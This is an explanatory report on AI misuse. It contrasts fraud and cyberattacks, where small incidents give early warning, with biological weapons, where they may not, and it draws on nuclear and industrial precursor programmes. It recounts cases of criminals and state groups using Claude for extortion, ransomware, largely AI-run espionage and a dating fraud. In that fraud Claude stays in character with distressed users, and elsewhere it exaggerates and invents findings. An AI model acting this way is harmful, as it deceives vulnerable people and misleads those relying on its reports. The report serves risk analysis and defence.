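# AI misuse with and without early warning: cyber offence and fraud compared with biological weapons

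## The contrast and the terms it needs

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It excludes harm that a system causes on its own without anyone intending it. Developers and governments watch for misuse in several fields, including fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons. These three differ in how much people can learn from small incidents before a large one occurs. That difference affects when a developer should restrict a model and how strong the restrictions must be before the public gets access.

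Suppose a fraud ring starts using a language model to write its messages, and in the first month it cheats a few dozen people out of a few hundred dollars each. Some complain to their banks, an analyst notices that the complaints look alike, and the model's developer finds and closes the ring's accounts. The ring may well come back under other names, but by the time it is stealing millions, the banks, the police and the developer have all seen its methods many times.

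A small group might instead set out, with a model's help, to spread a contagious disease. If the group fails, it probably fails in private, and nobody outside learns that it tried. If it succeeds, the first public sign may be patients in hospital, and the disease can keep spreading from person to person whatever the group does next. Doctors, police and the model's developer would have had no earlier, smaller successful attack to learn from.

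Fraud and most cybercrime are graded domains of misuse, meaning that harms of many sizes occur in them and the small ones are frequent and visible. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Biological attack is usually considered a first-event domain, one in which the first serious success could already be a catastrophe. It may lack precursors, which are smaller events that share causes with a larger one, come before it, and happen where someone can observe them in time to act.

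### How Anthropic and OpenAI put it

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic explains why it prioritises the danger that individuals or small groups might use its models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons. It argues that even a modest rise in that risk matters, partly because robust defences are harder to build against such weapons than against cyberattacks, and partly because an attack might come without early warning signs. An appendix generalises the second point, stating that the harder it is to get early warning of a threat and respond to it, "the more appropriate a focus on prevention is."

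Anthropic lists this criterion among "additional factors", after three weightier considerations: a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood, a clear role for AI in creating the risk, and a check against history. The check against history counts against prioritising biological weapons. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or not very damaging, unless it has specific reasons to think AI will change the pattern, and it concedes that chemical and biological terrorism has so far been rare, with limited casualties. But the same thin record is also a reason to worry, because it means an attack would come without early warning. Anthropic concludes that the worry is justified because it thinks AI could remove the shortages of knowledge and skill that have held attackers back, though it admits that any assessment of this is still very uncertain.

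An invented example shows the problem with a thin record. Suppose that one type of fraud produces a thousand incidents a year at a million dollars each, and that a biological catastrophe costing ten trillion dollars has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening each year. (Ten trillion is a plausible figure, since the estimates of lost output from COVID-19 that Anthropic collects include $8.5 trillion over two years and $28 trillion over six.) Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability, which here is a billion dollars a year in both fields. Now suppose a new model makes both kinds of event ten times as likely. Fraud investigators know within weeks, because they are getting ten cases where they used to get one. The biological risk has risen to one in a thousand per year, but the chance of ten years passing without an attack has only dropped from about 99.9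 percent to about 99 percent. A decade without an attack would therefore give people almost no evidence of whether the annual risk had been one in ten thousand or one in a thousand.

For cyber misuse, Anthropic's threat intelligence staff instead watch how attackers use AI models so that the company can develop matching defences. This approach makes sense if there are plenty of attackers to watch. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has four capability thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August risk report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls it odd to keep cyber out of the core threat models. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyber risks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice the company needs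 to deal with them.

OpenAI chooses its priorities by other criteria. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks a capability most closely, testing for it and preparing safeguards ahead of time, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can trace a causal path from the most advanced AI to a severe harm. It must be measurable, so that OpenAI can build or borrow evaluations whose results closely follow the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe, meaning that it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The risk must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, with that type of attacker or for that cost, using the tools that existed without frontier AI (OpenAI gives 2021 as a reference year). Finally, the harm must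 be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it as soon as the event occurs, or that it is inevitable because no feasible measure would repair it.

Three areas pass the tests: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. The list therefore does not separate biology from cyber, in large part because the fifth test concerns what happens after the harmful event, while Anthropic's criterion concerns what happens before it. A cyberattack that stops a country's hospitals in an afternoon counts as instantaneous even if a hundred smaller attacks led up to it. The "or" in the test also means that a fast harm qualifies even when engineers can repair it. OpenAI comes closer to Anthropic's point in a footnote, where it says that experience with released models is a good source on existing risks, but that new risks may call for significant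 safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the five tests as a way of picking out risks to prepare for in advance. It moves persuasion out of the framework, to be dealt with through usage rules and investigations of actual misuse, which is close to how one would treat a graded domain. OpenAI treats cyber more seriously. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the higher of the framework's two cyber thresholds.

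### Uplift, capability thresholds and safeguards

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. The two domains differ in how this comparison can be made. For cyberattacks and fraud, there are real cases to study. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) examines actual misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and attempts to assess how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, in speed, scale and depth.

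For biological weapons, researchers have to rely on stand-ins for real attacks. In one trial Anthropic describes, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 percent on the graders' scale, and those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent, an uplift of about two and a half times. Every participant still ran into critical failures. Anthropic says it finds it hard to judge how much a better score on paper would help a real attacker through months of practical work, and there is no body of past attacks to check the answer against.

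Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk other available models already create. A model can give large uplift over a search engine but add little marginal risk if a rival's model of similar ability is already available with weaker protections.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while still in development. Developers set thresholds in advance so that they act on what a model can do, without waiting for someone to misuse it.

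Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from being misused. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, separate models that block requests and answers they classify as dangerous, and they monitor use and close accounts. Some give vetted users trusted access, meaning abilities they withhold from the public. Anthropic, for instance, lifts its biological classifiers for certain customers with a legitimate need. Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. With open weights, where the developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody can undo the release, and a warning that arrives afterwards is much less useful, even in a graded domain.

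### What counts as a catastrophe

The claim that a first event "could already be a catastrophe" depends on how catastrophe is defined, and the definitions in use differ widely. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets the lowest threshold. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage or loss, from a single incident.

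OpenAI uses two thresholds for harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) adopts figures close to California's for legal purposes: more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from one incident. Its Preparedness Framework sets the thresholds for "severe harm" at thousands of people harmed and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which makes the dollar figure at least a hundred times higher. Anthropic gives no figure for "catastrophic risk". It reserves the term for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and expressly declines to tie its policy to the statutory numbers. Its closest equivalent is its threshold for novel weapons, which refers to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Yet when Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for legislators in June, it recommended a definition in line with California's.

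These choices affect which domain a threat seems to belong to. A biological attack that killed sixty people would be a catastrophe under SB 53, but on Anthropic's looser reading it might be closer to a precursor, a terrible event that still gave governments time to act before something far worse happened.

The words "single incident" also narrow California's definition. A fraud operation that took two thousand dollars from each of a million people would cost them two billion, twice California's figure, but it would be hard to describe a million thefts as one incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such condition. The California definition also covers only certain conduct by the model. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists several kinds, including expert-level help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous cyberattack.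 Helping a person is enough in the case of weapons, but a cyberattack in which a hacker steers the model throughout may not count as autonomous.

### Size, warning and repair

Discussions of AI misuse often treat three separate questions as one: how large the worst harm is, whether smaller harms come first, and whether anyone can repair the damage. They are easy to confuse because all three answers are worrying in the case people fear most, a pandemic started on purpose. It could be enormous, could come without a smaller successful attack before it, and could not be undone. In other cases, only some of the answers are worrying.

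Election interference could do very great harm, but many smaller harms would come first. OpenAI counts the manipulation of public opinion among its systemic risks, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, but thinks monitoring after release is the better tool for much of it, including influence operations. This is reasonable only if early operations tend to be visible and society can recover from them. Anthropic reasons similarly about chemical weapons, which it expects could reach catastrophic scale only through many smaller attacks.

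Damage can be irreparable even when there is plenty of warning, as leaks of medical records show. Breaches of every size are common, so a hospital's security staff have many precursors to study. But once a patient's diagnosis is public, nobody can make it private again, and the staff can only use what they learn to protect other patients.

Damage can also be repairable when no warning came. Suppose attackers use a kind of flaw that nobody has exploited before to shut down a city's payment system overnight, with no smaller attack beforehand. If the operators kept good backups, shops can take cards again within days, and the city loses a week's trade.

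## What makes a small incident a warning of a large one

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood its approach instructions near Dulles Airport, outside Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported the mistake, and the airline alerted all its pilots. Six weeks later, in poor weather, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake and flew into the same mountain, killing everyone on board. The TWA crew knew nothing of the earlier incident because airlines had no established way of sharing such reports, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

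United's near miss met most of the conditions for a small incident to warn of a large one. It had the same cause as the crash, the crew survived and reported it, and there were six weeks left to act. But a warning also has to reach someone able to respond, and the alert went only to United's own pilots.

The remaining condition is frequency, and its importance depends on what people want to learn from the precursor. People could learn from one near miss how a crew could hit that mountain, but they would have needed reports from a great many approaches to work out how often crews would hit it.

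### What people get from precursors

People can use precursors to estimate how often large events will happen, to learn how they happen, or as a motive to act. The Academy's committee, which drew on specialists from aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and health care, calls similar uses monitoring, modelling and mindfulness.

An estimate needs many events, recorded the same way each year. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, argues that enough events must occur in the period to calculate a meaningful rate. A whole industry may have enough deaths each year for its fatality rate to be meaningful, but a single refinery can go many years without one, so its managers have to count something more common. AI developers may face the same difficulty. One company might see three attempts at some kind of misuse in a year, too few to show a trend, when the whole industry has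 seen sixty.

People can learn how things go wrong from a single odd event. An unusual cold-temperature incident preceded the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, and Hopkins says the company should have treated it as a warning. This kind of incident was too rare and too ill-defined to count, so it would have been useless as a statistic.

Precursors are weakest at motivating people to act. The National Academy of Engineering points out that an incident that stops short of disaster is ambiguous, because something went wrong but the defences held. People can reasonably disagree about which matters more, and those who would have to pay for changes have an incentive to stress that the defences held. A company that knew of a precursor and did nothing may also face greater legal liability after an accident, so some firms prefer to pass on such news by word of mouth.

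A field can supply one of these things without the others. For example, tests of an AI model may show in some detail how it could help an attacker without showing how often people will try to use it that way.

### How the nuclear industry counts accidents that did not happen

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the best-known precursor programme since 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. That accident happened partly because a relief valve stuck open and operators misread the signals. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced much the same problem a year and a half earlier and stopped it in time. The plant's managers documented the event and learned from it, but told nobody outside.

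The Accident Sequence Precursor programme is meant to catch such events. When something goes wrong at a reactor, such as a pump failing a test or a storm cutting off outside power, the law requires the operator to report it. Operators almost always comply, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), because the regulator keeps inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, then checks the reports against a list of criteria and drops about 85 percent. An analyst reviews the rest, often with a quick worst-case calculation, and drops more.

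For the remaining events, the analyst adjusts a risk model of the plant to match what happened, marking the failed equipment as failed. The model then gives the probability that the plant's other defences would also have failed, allowing core damage. For a shutdown or a loss of power, the result is the conditional probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was out of order but no emergency required it, the result is the increase in the probability of core damage during the time it was unavailable. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, though the threshold for shutdowns is often higher. At one in a thousand it becomes a "significant" precursor, and the Commission reports it to Congress. A second analyst and a manager check the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment before the Commission publishes it.

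As a simplified example, suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power. The plant has two backup generators, each of which fails one time in twenty. If both fail, the operators still have a nine-in-ten chance of restoring power before the core overheats. The chance of core damage is then one in 4,000 (1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10). If one generator is out for maintenance that day, the chance is one in 200. Even if power is restored and nobody is hurt in either case, the second event was twenty times as likely to damage the core.

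The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently, which may be wrong. If one bad batch of fuel can stop both, the real danger is much greater than calculated. The Academy's committee considers finding such links one of the best uses of precursor data. If two kinds of failure occur together more often than the model predicts, engineers learn that something links them.

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a typical year. Plants issued 165 reports, the first screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 turned out to be precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor, a generator failure that had no event report. The programme's analysts have also used old records to estimate how likely past incidents were to lead to core damage. They put the chance at one in a thousand for the 1977 valve incident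 at Davis-Besse, and at 40 percent for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks.

Core damage is far too rare to measure its frequency by counting accidents, but it can be estimated from near misses of known seriousness. A hundred events that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing core damage add up to 0.1 expected accidents. The programme's first study reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years. The estimate fell to 0.16 for 1980 and 1981. Sattison attributes the lower risk partly to more reliable systems and added protections, but warns that the models and selection rules have changed too often for the reports to show a long-run trend.

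Not much of this carries over to misuse. The law doesn't require failed attackers to report their attempts, and no one can model attackers as well as engineers can model a reactor. If an AI company blocks a suspicious request, it cannot calculate how likely the request was to end in an attack, because that depends on what the person wanted, what else they had and what they would have tried next. Unlike a broken valve, a person who finds one route closed may also look for another. The Commission's programme leaves out security-related reports.

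### Heinrich's triangle and the Texas City explosion

Companies without such models often rely on a much simpler tool, a ratio of minor accidents to major ones. H. W. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial safety, studied accident records from insurance companies and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* reports that the ratio came from 550,000 mechanical accidents, of which 1,666 caused death or major injury and 48,334 caused minor injury. People usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injuries at the top.

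The triangle is unobjectionable as a count of past accidents if the data were good, which some of Heinrich's critics doubt. Many managers took it to mean that minor and major accidents have common causes, so reducing minor accidents must also reduce major ones. Hopkins cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who thinks this reading was a mistake from the start. In the foundry study, for example, researchers knew of one sand-casting explosion in China since 2001 and inferred from the triangle that there had also been 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 harmless ones that they did not know of. But Heinrich's ratio describes many kinds of mechanical accident taken together, and explosions need not follow it.

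In the late 1980s Taubitz, a safety director at General Motors, noticed that the hazards killing the company's workers were unrelated to those causing sprains and strains. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Taubitz recalls that a huge barrier to explaining this was senior managers' belief in the safety triangle, the idea that frequent minor injuries predict fatal ones.

The criticism became much harder to ignore after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), it killed 15 people and injured 180, and was the worst American industrial accident since 1990. BP had been tracking its injury rates, which were improving. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken false confidence from these figures, according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Energy (2007). ISHN's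 *Accidents just happen* reports that John Mogford, a senior BP executive, told a safety conference in 2006 not to "get seduced by personal accident measures".

Most injuries at a refinery have causes such as falls, crushing and vehicles, whereas explosions come from flammable material escaping from pipes and tanks. Handrails and better boots reduce those injuries but do nothing to prevent explosions. Hopkins observes that nobody in aviation would judge how likely an airline's planes are to crash by its record of staff injuries.

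Texas City did have precursors of the right kind. In the year before the explosion, the refinery had numerous fires and several hundred releases of material, and Baker's panel recommended that BP count such events. They were frequent enough that counting them would have shown whether safety was getting better or worse. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the Chemical Safety Board's investigators, who found that warning signs had been present for several years and that company officials had not intervened effectively.

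Anyone who counts AI misuse can repeat BP's error. A fall in the number of scam messages written with a model suggests that the scam problem is easing. It is evidence of a lower risk of attacks on power grids only if scams and those attacks need the same skills and get past the same defences, which the count does not measure.

### Estimating rare large losses from common small ones

Even when small and large incidents share their causes, it can be hard to estimate the number of large ones from the number of small ones. Losses from many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, at least among the larger events. Under a power law, the share of incidents above some floor *m* that also exceed a larger size *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*. The exponent *a* describes how quickly incidents become rarer with size, and a low exponent means a "heavy tail", with relatively many huge events.

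Take a floor of a million dollars and ask how many incidents exceed a billion, a thousand times as much. If the exponent is 1, the answer is one in 1,000. If it is 0.7, the answer is one in about 126, because 1,000 to the power 0.7 is about 126. Suppose that 2,000 incidents a year cost more than a million dollars:

| Exponent | Share that also exceed a billion dollars | Expected number of such incidents |
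|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 126 | 16 a year |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 a year |
| 1.4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 every eight years |

All three rows start from the same 2,000 incidents, so an insurer with a perfect count of million-dollar losses still could not tell which row it was in. It would need to know the exponent, which depends on the sizes of the largest losses, and it has the fewest examples of those.

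The exponents at both ends of the table are close to ones measured in real data. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) studied deaths in terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968 and found an exponent of about 1.4 in the form used here (the paper describes the curve differently and reports 2.4). Among the deadlier attacks, those that kill ten times as many people are therefore about 25 times as rare. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) counted the personal records lost in data breaches and found an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. Within that margin, breaches a thousand times as large could be anywhere from about 63 to 250 times as rare. This exponent is for records lost, and dollar losses may have a different tail.

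Even a large dataset can leave the probability of a very deadly attack uncertain. Clauset and Woodard (2013) used data on thousands of terrorist attacks to estimate the probability that at least one as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 would occur after 1968, and could narrow it only to between 11 and 35 percent.

With an exponent of 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite. In practice, one or two events make up much of the total loss, and the average jumps whenever an event sets a new record. The nuclear figures are similarly lopsided. Hunter found that two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, so an analyst who missed only those two would have missed most of the risk.

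Extending a power law beyond the largest event on record assumes that larger events would follow the same law. There may instead be a ceiling on losses, since thieves cannot take more than their victims have. The method also assumes that small and large incidents are recorded equally reliably, and that future incidents will arise from the same process as past ones.

New technology can upset the last assumption in two ways. If a tool lets every fraud ring work twice as fast, there are twice as many incidents of every size, the exponent stays the same, and investigators can still forecast the large cases correctly by counting the small ones. If the tool instead lets a ring exploit one weakness against ten thousand victims in a night, the number of incidents may hardly change while the tail gets heavier, and investigators may not find out until some of the very large losses have occurred.

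### How much a quiet record rules out

If no event has occurred, there are no event sizes to fit a curve to, and the only data is the length of the quiet period. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95 percent upper bound on the annual rate at about 3/*n* after *n* years without an event.

If events arrive at random at a constant rate *r* per year, the probability of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). The bound is the rate at which that probability is 5 percent. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

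Twenty-five years without an event therefore rule out only rates above about 12 percent a year, or roughly one event every eight years. Ruling out rates above 1 percent would take 300 such years, and ruling out the one-in-a-thousand annual risk in the earlier example of a biological catastrophe would take 3,000.

There may be good reasons to think the risk is far below the 12 percent bound, for instance that few groups have ever wanted to carry out such an attack and most of those lacked the skill. But those reasons come from studying the groups, and the years without an attack add little to them.

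The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an event, and that the rate stayed constant. New technology undermines the second assumption. If lack of skill protected the world for 23 years, and AI models then began to supply the skill, only the two years since then are evidence about the present rate. Two years without an event give an upper bound of one and a half events a year, which rules out almost nothing. An analyst can try to use the older record by estimating the old rate and multiplying it by however much AI has raised the danger. That may be the best available method, but the multiplier has to come from tests of the models or from expert judgement, and any error in it causes a proportional error in the result.

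### Hard cases

Some incidents that look like precursors are only partly so. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about household poisons and then makes a colleague ill. As in a mass chemical attack aided by a chatbot, a person wanted to hurt someone and the model's safeguards failed to stop him. But a mass attack would also take months of difficult work, which he never attempted. Ten more such poisonings would be strong evidence about the safeguards, and perhaps about how many people are willing to misuse a chatbot, but almost none about whether anybody could do the difficult work.

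Other incidents have the right causes but go unnoticed. The nuclear programme's guidance gives a similar example, in which a reactor shuts down, all the equipment it needs works, and the event looks routine. Twenty days later a backup pump fails a test, and engineers work out that it would not have run during the shutdown either, so the shutdown was more dangerous than anyone had realised. The regulator can discover this because plants test their pumps on a schedule. There is no equivalent test for groups that tried to make a weapon, failed and gave up. If they used a model that its developer runs, there may be traces in the logs, but if they downloaded an open-weight model there may be none. When nobody detects the attempt, the record shows no incident and the world looks safer than it was.

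Finally, people may see and understand a precursor and still not respond adequately. Insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's external tank and struck the orbiter on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. After a serious strike in December 1988, NASA inspected the orbiter with some care. In a 1993 risk study, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck concluded that falling foam could cause enough damage to destroy a shuttle on re-entry, and that this was likely enough to deserve attention. But shuttles kept returning despite the strikes, and NASA's engineers and managers came to regard them as inevitable and either harmless or an acceptable risk. In 2003 a piece of foam pierced *Columbia*'s left wing during ascent, and the orbiter broke up on its way back. The investigators concluded that repeated strikes without an accident had led NASA to mistake them for normal operation.

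## The record of AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks

If fraud and cyberattacks are graded domains, the record should show many small harms and far fewer large ones, with the small ones discovered early enough to serve as warnings. The evidence comes mainly from victims and AI developers. Victims report their losses to the police, usually without knowing what tools the criminals used. AI developers can see criminals using their tools, but often cannot see what happens to the victims.

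### What victims report

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. In 2024 it received 859,532 complaints, with losses of $16.6 billion.

The average loss is about $1,100 for phishing, in which criminals pose as someone trustworthy to get passwords or money, and about $123,000 for business email compromise, in which they impersonate a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. Some criminal organisations take far more in total. Victims reported losing $48.7 million to one network in Noida, India, which cheated more than 600 Americans before Indian police, working with the FBI, raided its call centre in December 2025.

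The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 each. That is roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI, account for most of the AI-related losses, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubles what a criminal can steal. Among investment scams alone, the average loss was $145,000 where the victim mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. For romance scams, the average was lower in AI-related complaints, at $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall.

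The AI count is also almost certainly too low, because victims can report AI only if they notice it. The FBI makes this point about investment scams, where victims linked $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses to AI. The long-run trend doesn't show how much AI has contributed either. Reported losses more than doubled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and then took three years to double again.

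*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the FBI's total as a lower bound on the harm. It puts worldwide harm at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, based on an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026). They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses and a survey of American individuals, both scaled up to the whole world, with global spending on cybersecurity. Their total therefore includes the cost of defence as well as losses to criminals, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations, which are harder to measure.

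If AI added $50 billion a year to the global total, the harm would be enormous but hard to detect by comparing two estimates with margins of error in the hundreds of billions. The FBI's figure greatly understates the total, but it is better for spotting changes because the FBI collects complaints in much the same way each year.

### What Anthropic caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes mostly small cases. A recruitment scammer had Claude turn clumsy messages into fluent English to fool job seekers in Eastern Europe. A novice built malware that would normally take more skill, and another user worked on a system for breaking into security cameras with leaked passwords. Anthropic could not confirm that any of the three had succeeded. The most developed operation was a political influence business that ran more than 100 fake social media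 accounts and engaged with tens of thousands of real ones.

By August 2025 Anthropic was reporting more serious cases. One criminal had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a data-theft campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless victims paid between $75,000 and $500,000. Claude did much of the hands-on work and analysed stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand. In another case, a seller in Britain who seemed unable to write ransomware without help used Claude to produce it, then sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200.

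Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that required much less human involvement. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators still had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work.

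Anthropic predicted that these techniques would spread and that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker its investigators had studied was working this way. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of what the espionage group built to coordinate its AI agents.

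The attackers in the 2026 cases varied widely. A group of Chinese-speaking spies, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit.

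The extortionist of August 2025 was a criminal and came before the state campaign, so it would be too simple to say that amateurs copied AI-run hacking from states. Later, attackers of all kinds could leave more of the work to AI.

Anthropic warns that the 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" because it picked the most notable and novel ones. Some of the apparent escalation since early 2025 may therefore come from better detection or a different choice of cases. Anthropic also sees only the use of its own models, and the attackers it catches may be less careful than those it misses. Outsiders have corroborated parts of the record. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage operation. The reports are good evidence that medium-sized attacks happen and that defenders see some of them, but a forecaster would also need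 the ratio of small attacks to large ones, which the reports can't provide.

### A lone hacktivist

In spring 2026 a politically motivated, French-speaking hacker began attacking European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and companies that supplied their software. Anthropic attributes the campaign to one person. It lasted a month and used access to Claude stolen from legitimate customers. Those customers paid for the computing, and their normal activity helped hide the attacks. AI agents researched the targets, reviewed code and checked the findings of other AI models.

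The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one of them, a platform for managing political campaigns. Some of those records included people's political opinions. Other victims lost lists of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, including some from minors. At one media outlet, the hacktivist collected technical details about thousands of readers' browsers while looking for a way into editorial staff's accounts.

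The hacktivist then built a search engine for the stolen data. It combined that data with tens of millions of rows from other leaks, including national health identifiers and information from breaches of justice systems. Visitors could use it on the dark web to search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Anthropic calls this one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted software engineering in a mass attack on privacy.

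This case mostly fits the description of a graded domain. The hacktivist may have failed against as many as 28 targets and still had plenty of material to publish. Defenders could have learned about many of the methods from earlier attacks, although the hacktivist also exploited an undocumented flaw. But the worst harm, such as the exposure of medical records, is hard to reverse.

### A dating network run mostly by AI

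A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 94 per person.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited as gig workers and paid for messages, video calls and following users on social media. They were there mainly to make the apps look genuine, since Claude could not appear on a live video call. Another company's AI model suggested three replies for the workers to choose from. Users, mainly in the United States, got a limited number of messages and matches and had to buy virtual coins to continue. The studio also faked likes and profile visits, and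 tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Claude recognised the potential harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time would be unlikely to identify a fraud like this, but an investigator who looks at thousands of accounts together can see the pattern.

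Anthropic had described a similar but smaller case in August 2025, in which a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users helped romance scammers write to their victims. The bot advertised Claude as its "high EQ model". It wrote messages for human scammers to send, while the dating studio's personas carried on whole conversations by themselves. The earlier case was a fair warning of the studio's operation but did not prevent it.

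Anthropic does not say how much money the dating network took. Even if the total was large, it would have come from many small purchases, unlike the harm from most of the cyber threats that concern governments. According to the FBI, online fraud cost victims $17.7 billion in 2025, across about 453,000 complaints. None of the fraud networks described in the FBI's annual report came close to the $1 billion that California's law requires of a single incident. Even the losses from all AI-related complaints combined were about $893 million.

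Small frauds already make up most of the harm, so investigators don't need to use them to predict a large one. They only need to know whether the number of small frauds and the average loss from each are rising. The harm isn't only financial. In 2025 one FBI programme for victims of cryptocurrency scams referred 38 people for suicide intervention.

### Why the harm comes in many sizes

Criminals can make many attempts because they usually lose little when one fails, and they don't need every attempt to succeed. An extortionist who demands money from 17 organisations can make a profit if one of them pays, and a spy who gets into only a few of 30 targets still obtains secrets.

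Anthropic argues that AI reduces the cost of an attack while leaving the potential payoff much the same. In a hypothetical example, a gang spends $20,000 in labour on each attempted intrusion and succeeds one time in ten. Each success costs $200,000 on average, so the gang attacks only organisations that might pay more than that. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $1,000 at the same success rate, the break-even point falls to $10,000, and a dental practice that could pay $30,000 becomes worth attacking.

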